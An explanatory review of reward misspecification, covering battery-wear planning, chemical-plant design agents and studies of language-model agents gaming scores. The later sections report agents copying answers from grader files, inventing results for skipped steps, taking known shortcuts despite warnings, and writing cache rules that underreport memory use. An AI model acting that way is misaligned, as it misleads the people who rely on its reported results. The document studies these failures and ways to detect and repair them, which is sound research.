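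| How the planner treated wear | Lifetime revenue (£ million) | Years until 20% of capacity was lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored it | 4.02 | 13.8 |
| Limited daily use | 4.38 | 15.2 |
| Simple charge, cycle ageing only | 4.92 | More than 20 |
| Simple charge, both kinds | 4.60 | More than 20 |
| Detailed charge, cycle ageing only | 4.76 | 16.6 |
| Detailed charge, both kinds | 5.32 | 18.7 |

The planner that accounted in detail for the cost of both kinds of ageing earned 32% more overall than the one that ignored wear, but ignoring wear brought in the most money in the early years. An operator who tested the strategies for only a year or two would have chosen the one with the lowest lifetime revenue. The drone's one-month training episodes had the same problem, but this study used realistic prices and a widely used battery model.

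Revenue divided by battery lifetime was about £291,000 a year when the planner ignored wear and £285,000 a year under the best plan. Ignoring wear raised annual revenue by only 2%, and the battery wore out almost five years sooner.

These revenue figures exclude the price of the battery. If the owner replaces each worn-out battery with an identical one, doing so after 13.8 years instead of 18.7 adds about £19,000 a year in costs for every £1 million that a battery costs. Ignoring wear brings in about £6,000 a year more, so it pays only if a battery costs less than roughly £340,000. A battery that cheap would earn back its price in little more than a year. This rough calculation ignores interest and changes in battery prices.

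Accounting for wear also changed how the planner used the battery. When the planner ignored wear, it spread the battery's capacity fairly evenly over the available services and kept a similar mix throughout. The best plan gave more weight in the early years to a service that absorbs short bursts of power when the grid's frequency is too high. It sold the absorbed electricity later, which helped keep the battery's average charge low and so slowed calendar ageing. The service's share of capacity fell from about 27% in the first year to 17% in the twentieth, as the plan adapted to the ageing battery.

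### When the charge for wear is wrong

Overestimating wear can also reduce revenue. The simple charges made heavy use look more damaging than it was, so the planner avoided it too much. With a simple charge for both kinds of ageing, it assigned 86% of the battery's first-year capacity to absorbing short bursts of power, which causes little wear but leaves less capacity for more profitable trading. Lifetime revenue was £4.60 million, well below the best plan but still above the £4.02 million from ignoring wear.

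Adding a missing cost doesn't always help. Including calendar ageing raised revenue by 11.8% with the detailed wear charge but lowered it by 6.5% with the simple one. The simple charge was already too high, so the extra term made the planner even more cautious. Engineers who add a missing term to a reward should therefore check whether another term already compensates for its absence.

Part of that 6.5% loss arises because the simulation stops after 20 years. Under the most cautious plan, the battery could still lose another 2.4 percentage points of capacity before reaching its limit. The plan had earned about £261,000 for each point lost, so the remainder might bring in another £600,000 or so, which the 20-year total leaves out. Including it would bring the cautious plan close to the best plan's £5.32 million, though the cautious plan would need more years to earn the money.

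The totals are also undiscounted, so a pound earned in year 18 counts as much as a pound earned in year 1. When Xia and colleagues discounted later revenue, the advantage of the best plan shrank. That plan stayed ahead up to a discount rate of about 15% a year, and ignoring wear became the best strategy only at 19.9%. An owner who discounts at that rate loses nothing by ignoring wear. Most owners would have a lower rate, so a planner that omits wear would run their batteries as if they valued later revenue far less than they do.

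### Reinforcement learning and the price of a charge

*Deep reinforcement learning-based joint real-time energy scheduling for green buildings* (2025) addresses the cost of battery wear in reinforcement learning. Every hour, its agent decides how much to charge or discharge a building's fixed battery and the batteries of parked electric cars. The building also has solar panels. According to the paper, an objective based only on the building's operating costs leads to overuse of the batteries, and earlier studies overlooked how differently the two types of battery age.

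To put wear into the reward, the researchers calculate a price for each unit of energy that passes through a battery:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{battery price per kWh} \times \text{capacity lost (kWh)}}{\text{total energy charged and discharged (kWh)}}$$

The wear cost per kilowatt-hour, α, is updated at the end of each training episode and charged to the agent during the next. For the fixed battery, α starts at 0.35 yuan, so storing one kilowatt-hour and releasing it later costs about 0.70 yuan in wear. That is more than half of what the best trade could earn in summer, when the gap between the highest and lowest electricity prices is 1.34 yuan. If the reward omitted wear, the agent could increase its reward by trading on much smaller price differences, and many of those trades would cost more in wear than they earned.

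Omitting wear would also make the simulation understate the building's operating costs. The understatement wouldn't equal the regret, because any policy that used the batteries would cause some wear. Measuring the regret would require training an agent without the wear charge, adding the cost of the wear it caused, and comparing its total cost with that of an agent trained on the full reward.

With the charge in place, the agent learned to use the fixed battery first and draw on the cars only when electricity prices or the building's demand were high. This spared the car batteries, which in the study's models lost on average 56% more capacity than the type used in the fixed battery after 6,000 cycles under the same conditions.

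The formula is still an approximation. Within an episode, it assigns the same wear cost to every kilowatt-hour, so one very deep discharge costs the agent no more at the time than several shallow ones that deliver the same energy. In the study's own model, however, deep discharges damage the fixed battery disproportionately. The researchers also calculate calendar ageing at the end of an episode, reasoning that it isn't directly linked to each action. But in their model it increases with the battery's average charge, which the agent controls. If that cost doesn't reach the reward that trains the agent, the agent has no incentive to keep the charge low. In the grid study, planning for calendar ageing was worth 11.8% of revenue when the ageing cost was modelled in enough detail.

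*A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Optimal Control in Microgrids* (2025) charges for wear more directly. In a microgrid, which is a small local electricity network, the agent's reward is its trading profit minus the value of the battery life it uses up. If a battery counts as worn out when 20% of its capacity is gone, each percentage point lost costs one twentieth of the price of a new battery, which would be 15 euros for the drone's 300-euro battery. This is the remedy suggested earlier for the drone's short episodes. The charge is based on the price of a new battery, so it can differ from the future revenue lost to the wear.

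Simplifications like these have a practical cause. Rainflow counting, a standard way to estimate battery damage, breaks an irregular record of charging and discharging into separate cycles and assigns damage to each according to its depth. A cycle's depth depends on later charging and discharging, so the damage from one hour's decision isn't fully known in that hour. *End-to-End Battery Dispatch with Exact Rainflow Degradation via Mixed-Integer Differentiable Predictive Control* (2026) notes that the procedure doesn't suit gradient-based learning methods. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by treating the damage as a number that arrives with the reward, but then it doesn't use what engineers know about how the damage arises. The paper proposes a method that trains a controller on the exact rainflow count. It also warns that a controller that optimizes only short-term trading can cycle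 a battery aggressively and quickly erode its capacity.

### Chemical plants designed by agents

Reinforcement-learning agents also design chemical plants. The simulator computes flows, temperatures and energy use, and a separate calculation turns these into a cost. In *Learn-To-Design* (2024), Al-Sakkari, Ragab and colleagues connected an agent to Aspen HYSYS, a commercial simulator, and had it adjust a plant that removes carbon dioxide from a power station's exhaust gas. A liquid solvent absorbs the carbon dioxide in one column and releases it in another. The agent chose settings such as the temperature and pressure of the incoming gas and the share of solvent to recycle. Its reward depended on the cost of removing each kilogram of carbon dioxide, and the researchers reported savings of up to 5.5%.

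That figure includes only what the cost calculation covers. The researchers used a textbook procedure and published prices for energy and solvent, so the calculation did include the main running costs. But if a setting that saves energy also makes the equipment corrode faster, and the procedure has no term for corrosion, the calculated saving could exceed the real one. An omitted cost would cancel the 5.5% improvement if the new settings raised it by just 5.5% of the total. This risk is hypothetical, and no one has found such a fault in the plant.

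Al-Sakkari and colleagues report a related problem in earlier work, where some agents that chose the equipment and its order as well as the settings proposed technically infeasible plants. They attribute this to the agents' lack of reasoning and propose constraining future agents with process engineers' knowledge, so that they can't select or connect equipment in ways that don't work. They also want human experts to supervise the whole process. Such constraints would exclude plants that can't operate, but they wouldn't account for the cost of early wear in plants that can.

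## Whether more capable or better informed agents respect missing costs

Experiments show that stronger optimizers, which find designs with higher simulated scores, often do more damage when the reward leaves something out. A more capable agent therefore may not fix problems such as fragile lens designs or worn-out batteries. There is less evidence on whether better informed agents, which know about a cost that the simulator omits, avoid these problems, and most of it comes from cases where the score is faulty in other ways.

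### Nine flawed rewards in four simulators

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, carried out the founding experiment on optimizer strength. They trained agents on rewards with deliberate faults, which they call proxies, and then judged the resulting policies by a true reward. They used four simulators:

- In the traffic simulator, the agent sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers, either where an on-ramp joins a highway or where the highway narrows.
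- The pandemic simulator models infections in a population based on Austin, Texas. Each day the agent sees test results and chooses whether to tighten, relax or keep the social-distancing rules, which have five levels.
- In the glucose simulator, the agent decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes.
- In the Atari game Riverraid, the agent flies a plane over a river and shoots at enemies.

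Some of the nine proxies include every relevant quantity but give one the wrong weight. Others replace one quantity with another, such as commute time with average speed. One measures the right quantity, speed, but only near the on-ramp.

Two proxies omit a cost entirely. The pandemic proxy includes infections and the severity of the rules but not the political cost of imposing them. The glucose proxy includes only the risk to the patient's health, while the true reward is the expected cost of treatment, including hospital visits and insulin. A lower health risk means fewer hospital visits, so the proxy reflects that cost indirectly, but it omits the cost of insulin. A wrong weight omits only part of a cost. If the true reward subtracts 1 point for each unit of acceleration and the proxy subtracts 0.2, the missing cost is 0.8 points per unit.

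### What happened as the agents became stronger

Pan and colleagues varied how capable or well informed the agents were in four ways. They changed the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. In Riverraid, they also varied the training time. In the traffic task, they rounded the agent's chosen acceleration to coarser or finer steps. In the pandemic task, they changed how many people the simulator tested at random, which made the agent's information about infections more or less accurate.

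| Change | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Larger networks | Usually rose | Fell for five of the nine proxies |
| Longer training (Riverraid) | Rose | Rose at first, then fell |
| Finer control (traffic) | Stayed about the same | Fell |
| More testing (pandemic) | Stayed about the same | Fell slightly |

The Riverraid result resembles the steel vessel, where thinning the wall saved money at first and then became ruinous. The last two rows are harder to interpret. If finer control didn't raise the proxy reward, the agent wasn't any better at optimizing it. One possible explanation is that many policies had nearly the same proxy reward but very different missing costs, so a small change in the agent's abilities could move it from one policy to another.

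More testing also gave the pandemic agent better information about infections, but not about the political cost, and its true reward didn't improve.

Five of the nine proxies did harm, including both that omit a cost entirely but only one of the four with a wrong weight. Nine cases are too few for a firm rule, but the pattern makes sense because an agent that is penalized for only part of a cost still has some reason to limit it. The fourth harmless proxy shows that stronger optimization isn't harmful in itself. It rewarded the Riverraid agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score. Larger networks shot less but survived much longer, and they scored points by passing checkpoints.

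### Why behaviour changed abruptly

For four of the five harmful proxies, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. In the on-ramp task with average speed as the proxy, agents with small networks merged onto the highway and slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their car on the ramp and never merged, so the cars on the highway didn't have to slow down.

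A small gain in the proxy can hide a large loss. In an invented example, 20 cars drive along an 1,800-metre highway at 20 metres per second, and one merging car would slow everyone, including itself, to 18. If it merges, the average speed is 18 and each trip takes 100 seconds. If it stops on the ramp, the average speed of the 21 cars rises to 19, a gain of about 6%. But the average trip then takes at least 114 seconds if the stopped car waits ten minutes, and at least 257 if it waits an hour.

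In this example, every additional second of waiting on the ramp keeps the average speed high, so an agent that discovers the benefit of waiting has no reason to stop at a short wait. This may be why the change is so sudden, since a small network may never find the strategy and a larger one that finds it will make the wait as long as possible.

The pandemic agents with larger networks changed in a less obvious way. They tightened the rules much earlier, before hospitals showed signs of trouble. This kept both intensive-care use and the average severity of the rules low, so the policy scored very well on the proxy. Its political cost comes from imposing strict rules when the public sees little sign of illness. In the glucose task, by contrast, the decline was gradual.

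Sudden changes make testing on small agents unreliable, because results from below the threshold are a poor guide to what happens above it. Checking whether the proxy and true rewards usually agree wouldn't be enough either, since Pan and colleagues found that the two were positively correlated in most of the harmful cases, even for fully trained agents. However, the evidence for the thresholds comes from a modest number of policies. For a separate task of detecting bad policies, Pan and colleagues' pandemic set had 13 policies with a clear label, 6 of them problematic.

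### The size of the losses

Pan and colleagues plot the rewards, and later studies of the same simulators give more of the numbers. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses a version of the pandemic simulator whose proxy reward gives a weight of 10 to infections, 0.1 to keeping the rules lenient and 0.01 to changing them smoothly. The true reward adds political cost with a weight of 10, the same as infections, the most heavily weighted term in the proxy.

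In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) measured how such omissions affect the true reward. They compared a reference policy with an agent trained on the proxy and another trained on the true reward. The table gives median true rewards over five training runs, and values closer to zero are better.

| Task | Reference policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
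|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |

In the pandemic task, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses a reference policy that imitates the strategies of real governments. Compared with that policy, training without the political cost more than doubled the loss, while training with it cut the loss by almost 80%. The simulator and learning task were otherwise the same, so the agent could find a good policy when the reward included the cost. In the traffic task, where the proxy was average speed, the loss was 25 times that of a standard model of human driving.

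The glucose figures come from a reversed version of the task. Laidlaw and colleagues made money the proxy and health the true reward, and their agent saved on insulin while the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. In the original version, agents with larger networks reduced the health risk but used so much insulin that the treatment cost more overall. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. In both versions, the agent neglected whatever the proxy left out. Whether money or health counts as the missing cost depends on whose interests the true reward represents.

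These later results confirm that the omissions are harmful. They don't show whether the harm grows with the agent's capability, because Laidlaw and colleagues didn't vary capability.

### Stronger language models trained on incomplete rewards

More recent experiments apply reinforcement learning to language models, which are networks trained on large amounts of text. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters to move a character across small grid worlds shown as text maps. One of these worlds has something close to a missing cost. A shortcut to the goal crosses a forbidden square, but the agent receives the penalty for crossing it only if a supervisor is present. The true reward includes the penalty either way.

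The two smallest models ended with a true reward near zero. In two of three runs, the 7-billion-parameter model reached a simulated reward of about 25 and a true reward of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model reached a simulated reward of about 40 and a true reward of about 25, although its training stopped early for lack of computing resources. The larger model therefore earned a higher true reward, unlike most of the large agents in the pandemic and traffic tasks. But the gap between its two rewards was still about 15 points, so it was no better at avoiding the penalty missing from the simulator.

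Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failure to poor exploration, since the models never discovered the safe path. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the failure. More exploration might not have helped, because the shortcut earns more simulated reward than the safe path when no supervisor is present.

In another world, the agent is meant to drive a boat around a track and earns reward for entering squares marked with arrows. The trained 7- and 14-billion-parameter models moved back and forth over one arrow, earning a simulated reward of about 22 and a true reward near 0. A much larger model, with no training on the task, completed laps and earned a simulated reward of 24 and a true reward of 48. The two behaviours earn nearly the same simulated reward, so even a perfect optimizer would gain little by choosing the laps.

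Longer training can also hurt language models when the fault is in the simulated world. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes agents that practised serving customers played by another language model. When the simulated customer's replies had almost no randomness, the agent's training reward rose faster and higher. But when the researchers tested that agent with a different model as the customer, its performance improved at first and then declined as training continued. An agent trained with more varied replies didn't show this decline.

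### Knowing a cost and being charged for it

Unlike an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, a language model has probably read about machining before it designs a part, and may be able to explain that deep pockets take a long time to cut. It may also know that batteries wear out and that suppliers charge for their services. A language model may therefore know about a cost even when the simulator leaves it out.

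Three things could make the agent avoid the cost: *knowledge* of the cost, meaning the agent could describe it if asked; an *instruction* to take it into account; or an *incentive*, meaning the agent's score falls when the cost rises. A language model can easily have the knowledge without the instruction or the incentive, for example if it is prompted only to maximize a score that leaves out milling.

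Training can override a model's knowledge when the reward doesn't reflect it. Suppose a language model's knowledge of machining leads it to choose the plain bracket 95% of the time at first, so the odds of choosing the pocketed one are 1 to 19. The pocketed bracket scores 1 euro more in the simulator. If each round of training multiplies each design's probability by e raised to its score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one, those odds grow by a factor of about 2.7 per round. They are roughly even after three rounds, and after six the model chooses the pocketed bracket 95% of the time.

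The knowledge delays the wrong choice by only about three rounds compared with a model that started at 50%. The trained model might still explain milling costs correctly, because the updates need only change its choices. Some training methods penalize moving away from the original model, which would make the original model's knowledge influence choices for longer.

A language model can also design things without further training if a program shows it earlier designs with their scores and asks for a better one. The model keeps all its knowledge, but a program that selects designs by score alone favours those in which that knowledge did the least to limit the cost missing from the simulator.

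### Language models that design computer systems

Computer-systems research comes closest to a language model designing something in a simulator. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes language models that write an algorithm, receive a score and try again, usually with a simulator in place of the real system. *SIRIS* (2026), which examines whether language models can tell when simulation errors matter, notes that the simulator's results also guide which designs the models explore next.

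*Vulcan* (2025) reports a cost that the score left out in such a search. The task was to manage a cache, a small, fast memory that stores data a computer is likely to need again. When the cache is full, a rule decides what to discard, and a good rule keeps requests for discarded data rare. Sophisticated rules also keep notes about each stored object, which take up memory. If an object takes 100 bytes and its notes take 10, a simulator that ignores the notes will fit 10% more objects into the cache than the real memory can hold.

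The language model wrote 50 rules. The researchers' program tested them on ten recorded workloads and fed the better ones back into later prompts. When the researchers read the code, they found that the rules stored extra information but consistently underreported the memory it used. The search appeared to improve by 3% to 5.1% on a simple rule that discards the oldest object first, but part of that gain came from the unreported memory.

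As with GenProg's sleeping programs, the score had a way to account for the resource but didn't capture its actual use. The language model had written the code that kept the notes, so it had the information it needed, but that doesn't prove that it understood the cost and chose to ignore it. The fault affected all 50 rules, presumably including those written before the model had seen any scores, which suggests a careless habit more than something it learned from feedback. In either case, the score did not reward correcting the fault.

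### Agents that recognize a shortcut and still take it

Evidence about knowledge and instruction is clearer in a different kind of task. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked seven language-model agents to write programs that make predictions from tables of data. The agents could repeatedly check their score on a public test, while the researchers kept a second test hidden. In one task, the same customers or devices could appear in both the training data and the public test, so a program could look up their earlier values instead of learning a general pattern. This raised the public score but was useless on the hidden test, which contained only new customers or devices.

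The lost accuracy on new data is a harm that the agent's score doesn't count, although it isn't literally an unpaid cost. Language-model judges, which the researchers checked against human labels, classified 57% of the runs as reward hacking. Another judge looked for signs that the agents had recognized the problem, such as naming the shortcut or questioning the method. For six of the seven agents, it found such signs in at least 88% of the hacked runs.

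Recognizing the shortcut was thus not enough to stop agents from taking it. But the judge looked for awareness only in runs that the other judges had agreed were hacking, so the experiment can't show whether awareness made hacking less likely. Awareness might offer some protection if agents recognized the shortcut more often in honest runs, but it would make no difference if they recognized it equally often in both.

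In half the runs, the prompt warned against this kind of shortcut, while the public score stayed the same. The warning reduced the hacking rate from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the improvement came from one model, GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. The rate for DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. In a smaller comparison, agents that had to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it cheated about as often (56.3%) as agents that didn't have to (55.6%).

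Instruction can make a larger difference when the agent isn't sure what the task is. Çağatan and Zhao normally withheld the goal from their models, so their grid-world results don't show what an agent does about a cost it knows. When they told one large model to complete laps of the boat track, its true reward rose from −9 to 22. Its simulated reward also rose, from −20 to 7, so the model didn't have to give up simulated reward to follow the instruction. An agent usually does have to give some up to avoid a missing cost, because the design that incurs the cost scores higher in the simulator.

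### Habits from earlier training

An agent also has incentives from its earlier training, which may leave it with a habit of pursuing scores. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 language models multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The models worked with files and software tools, and the prompt didn't mention cheating. An automatic monitor recorded exploits, such as copying answers from a file meant for the grader or inventing results for a step the model had skipped.

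The language models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share the same architecture and initial training on text. Developers then refined V3 mainly with examples of good answers, and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone. V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1–2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0–18.5%). R1-Zero's rate was higher in all four kinds of job.

Thaman warns that this comparison is observational. The two models differ in their entire later training, so R1-Zero's higher rate could be partly because it wasn't trained on V3's examples. Pairs of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed a difference in the same direction, but the models within each pair differ in even more ways.

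The benchmark also shows that general ability doesn't determine how often a model cheats. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the jobs and OpenAI's o3 completed 87.9%, but their exploit rates were 0% and 11.8%. Every model cheated more often on harder jobs. A typical honest solution needed 23 tool calls on the hard versions and 12 on the standard ones, while the opportunities to cheat stayed the same. Claude Opus 4.5's exploit rate rose to 1.2% and R1-Zero's to 22.3%. The rise for Opus is too small to be statistically reliable on its own, but the pattern across the 13 models is clear. A model that rarely cheats on easy designs may therefore cheat more when an honest solution is harder to reach.

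Making exploits harder had a much larger effect than the warnings in BAITBENCH. Stricter checks and restricted file access cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the models completed about as many jobs as before. The two benchmarks use different tasks and models, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, the results suggest that developers should rely more on fixing the score and the environment than on telling the agent to behave well.

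None of these exploits involves a missing production cost. A model that chooses the bracket with deep pockets may be doing exactly what its prompt asks, unlike one that breaks the rules by copying an answer key. Models trained not to cheat might therefore still ignore the cost of milling.

### An experiment that would isolate a known cost

No published experiment seems to have tested yet whether a language model avoids a real cost that it knows about but isn't penalized for. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) includes part of the design such a test would need. It trains a language model to find strategies in simulated institutions without showing it the formulas behind the simulation. For comparison, it gives a model background on the same institutions, but not the reward criteria, and asks it directly for a loophole. This tests what the model knows without training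 on the score. But because the prompt asks for a loophole, the comparison can't show whether the model would hold back if it weren't asked.

The drone bracket would suit a more direct test. Researchers would first ask the model to estimate the milling cost of several brackets, to confirm that it gives higher estimates for those with deep pockets. They would then train copies of the model under four conditions and calculate the milling cost of each recommended design themselves.

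| Condition | What the prompt says about milling | Does the score subtract milling? |
|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | Nothing | No |
| Stated cost | Gives its price | No |
| Instruction | Asks for the lowest total cost, including milling | No |
| Incentive | Nothing | Yes |

The first condition needs a control, since a model might avoid deep pockets only because they are rare in the drawings it has seen. The researchers could repeat the condition with an imaginary material and cutting process that make deep pockets cheap, and explain this in the prompt. If the model still avoided them, their rarity in those drawings would be a better explanation than their cost.

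The comparison should use designs with similar simulated scores, because a weak optimizer can have a low missing cost by failing to find the designs that score well by exploiting it. It should also continue throughout training. If the model avoids deep pockets at first but chooses them more and more often, the incentive is overriding its knowledge. If it keeps avoiding them even though this lowers its score, knowledge alone offers some protection.

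The researchers should also record what the model writes about its recommendation. A model might choose the pocketed bracket because it scores best, but add that milling it will be expensive. The design would still have the full missing cost, but an engineer who read the warning could correct the score before anyone made the bracket.

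## How missing costs are found and added

Engineers usually have only a recommended design and its score, and must work out from those what the simulator left out. If they also have a warning about expensive milling, they know which cost to add.

### Signs in the recommended design

The easiest sign of a missing cost to spot is a variable at the edge of its range. The agent that designed the steel vessel chose the thinnest permitted wall, whether the minimum was 0.1 or 0.5 centimetres. An engineer can check such a result by moving the limit and repeating the search. If the design moves with the limit, no cost in the simulator is stopping it before that point, and the engineer should ask what would go wrong further out. Sometimes nothing would, as when a drone climbs at full power because its motors can't do more. A cost can also be missing when no variable is at its limit. The grid-battery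 planner that ignored wear, for example, spread its capacity fairly evenly over the available services.

A more thorough check is to list everything the design uses, such as material, energy, labour and machine time, and look for each item in the reward. In *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents designed small robots from snap-together bricks, gears and motors. The basic task was only to cross an obstacle. The median successful design had 114 pieces, 2.6 times as many as the leanest successful design for the same task. People needed about 43 seconds per piece, so a typical robot took some 80 minutes to build, roughly 50 minutes more than a lean one. No task rewarded easy assembly, and the agents didn't optimize it. When the researchers asked for lighter robots, which made mass part of the task, the designs shrank to a median of 52% to 70% of their earlier mass,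 depending on the agent.

The last sign is performance that no expert can explain. Feldt grew suspicious of his aircraft simulator because the search found nearly perfect braking programs too quickly. Lehman and colleagues report a similar case from geophysics, in which Marc Schoenauer used evolutionary search to infer the layout of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. The best layouts scored very highly on the fitness function, a standard criterion in geology, but an expert saw that they were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks that nobody with experience of seismic data would accept.

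Past decisions by experts can also suggest costs to add. *GRACE* (2026), which describes an agent that designs particle-physics experiments, compares the agent's proposals with real detector upgrades. The proposals and upgrades went in broadly the same direction, but the upgrades also depended on cost, schedule and engineering feasibility, which the agent did not model.

Surprise alone is a poor reason to reject a design, since good new ideas are surprising too. Some of the robots in *RoboBuilder* were odd, including a cable car and a climber on printed hoops, but they worked when people built them.

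### A break-even test

A suspicion is easier to judge with a number attached. Suppose an experienced engineer would have made the vessel's wall 2 centimetres thick, while the agent recommends 0.1. The simulated costs are 200 and 10 euros, so the agent's design leads by 190 euros. By the earlier condition for a wrong ranking, choosing it is a mistake if

M(0.1) − M(2) > 190

The engineer can use this without a formula for failures. If one failure costs about 5,000 euros, the thin wall loses its advantage once it causes 0.038 extra failures per vessel, or about one for every 26 vessels. An engineer who knows how a one-millimetre steel wall behaves under pressure would expect far more failures than that. In the example, the actual difference in missing cost is 3,800 euros per vessel, equivalent to 0.76 extra failures, which is 20 times the break-even value.

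The same calculation works for the drone's bracket, where the pocketed design leads by 1 euro. On a milling machine that costs 60 euros an hour, the pocket can take at most one extra minute before that lead is gone. A machinist could immediately say whether that is realistic.

The test has to use the sum of all the missing costs, because four omissions that each add 50 euros to the thin wall will together reverse the choice, although none would alone. The result also depends on which alternative is used for comparison. For instance, a 2-centimetre wall passes the test against a 5-centimetre one. The test can't include costs that nobody has thought of, but when the lead is small, even a small omission could matter.

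### Scoring designs again in a fuller model

When a more complete model runs too slowly for training, engineers can search with a fast simulator and rescore the results in the slower model, which is how the tolerance analysis exposed the fragile lens. Flynn (2026), in *Fidelity Regret*, measured how much this helps in designing genetic circuits, which are sets of genes that switch one another on and off inside a living cell to compute a logical function. A designer assembles them from a library of parts, called gates, that biologists have measured in the laboratory. Flynn's fast simulator predicts a circuit's average output once it has settled, but has no term for metabolic load, the burden that running the circuit places on the cell's growth.

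Flynn scored all 21,362 designs in a restricted design space with both the simpler simulator and more detailed models, and so could compute the regret exactly. Flynn scaled regret from 0, when the simulator's top-ranked design is also the best in the detailed model, to 1, when it is the worst. In one yeast library, the simulator was fairly reliable when the detailed model measured signal quality (average regret 0.11) but badly misleading when it measured the burden on growth (0.80).

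Scoring designs twice also helps distinguish a faulty reward from a weak search. Flynn had language models propose circuits from the yeast library and refine them using the cheap score. With more refinement, regret on growth burden rose from 0.56 to 0.67, while regret on a measure of signal separation fell from 0.31 to 0.20 for the same proposals. The design that scored highest in the cheap simulator was already the best possible on signal separation, so better optimization helped on that measure. It did harm on growth burden because the simulator omitted that cost.

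Detailed scores use up computing time that the search could have had. One evaluation of growth burden cost as much as 2.2 cheap ones, and one of signal quality as much as 67. Flynn's best simple rule spent 34% of the budget on rescoring the cheap simulator's top designs:

| How the budget was spent | Mean excess regret |
|---|---|
| Cheap simulator only | 0.305 |
| Detailed model only | 0.034 |
| Cheap search, then 34% on rescoring | 0.016 |

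Flynn chose the 34% using the same data that produced these results, so another problem may need a different share. The detailed models are also based on laboratory measurements of single gates, and Flynn had no measurements of whole circuits to check them against.

Rescoring can only choose among the designs it is given. Suppose the factory's simulator ranks 100 walls, from 0.1 to 10 centimetres thick in equal steps, by the price of their steel. The ten cheapest go up to 1 centimetre, and rescoring them with failures included yields a vessel that costs 500 euros. The 20 cheapest include the best vessel, which costs 400 euros. But an agent near the end of its training may propose only walls between 0.1 and 0.12 centimetres, and the best of those costs about 3,345 euros. Engineers should therefore keep designs from early in the search as well as the final ones.

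Engineers can then fit a formula to the difference between the two scores, which estimates M(d), and use it to correct the reward during training. In Flynn's results, the formulas for signal quality explained 52% to 97% of the variation on randomly chosen test designs, but typically only 21% on the designs that the optimizers returned. For growth burden, they typically explained 74% on returned designs. Optimizers tend to leave the region where engineers have data, so a fitted estimate of the missing cost can fail on the designs they choose.

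### Comparing a new policy with a trusted one

Engineers who lack a fuller model may still have a policy they trust. Pan and colleagues built a benchmark for this situation, called Polynomaly, using their traffic and pandemic simulators. A detector receives an unknown policy and a trusted one, whose true reward is acceptable but not the highest possible. It must label the unknown policy acceptable or problematic without seeing the true reward. One of the researchers labelled the policies beforehand by their true rewards and left out the ambiguous ones.

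Their baseline detectors work in three steps:

1. Run the unknown policy in the simulator, 5 times for traffic or 32 times for the pandemic.
2. At regular intervals, compare the probabilities that the two policies give to each action in the current situation.
3. Combine these differences into one score, using either their average or their range. A higher score means a more suspicious policy.

One measure of difference is the Hellinger distance, which Pan and colleagues define, for a finite set of actions, as

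$$H(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left(\sqrt{P(a)}-\sqrt{Q(a)}\right)^2$$

The distance is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that never choose the same action. If the trusted policy keeps the pandemic rules unchanged with probability 0.9 and tightens them with probability 0.1, and the unknown policy has these probabilities swapped, the distance is 0.4. The other measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares each policy's probabilities with the average of the two.

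The table gives the chance that a detector scores a random problematic policy above a random acceptable one. Guessing would achieve 50%.

| Fault in the reward | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-ramp: wrong weight | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| On-ramp: speed measured only near the ramp | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| On-ramp: speed instead of commute time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
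| Bottleneck: wrong weight | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic: political cost omitted | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one fault. In the pandemic row, the clearest case of a missing cost, one detector did worse than guessing while another did well. This may be because the harmful policies tightened the rules unusually early but otherwise behaved normally, which would affect the range more than the average. However, there were only 6 problematic and 7 acceptable policies, so 88.1% means 37 correct pairs out of 42. An engineer who doesn't know the fault in advance also can't tell which detector to use.

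These detectors measure how far a policy differs from the trusted one, and a better policy also differs. Engineers can therefore use an alarm to decide which policy to inspect, but not to determine what costs it incurs. Pan and colleagues also point out that if developers build a detector into the training objective, the agent will optimize against it, so the detector would have to keep working as the agent learns to evade it.

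### Adding a charge for a known fault

Once designers know what the agent is exploiting, they can add a cost for it. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* describes one such repair from start to finish, in a room of 25 squares with four patches of dirt and a bin. The agent can move, vacuum up one patch at a time, empty it into the bin, or cover a patch with a rug. The proxy reward counts the squares that a sensor doesn't read as dirty, while the true reward counts the patches that reach the bin.

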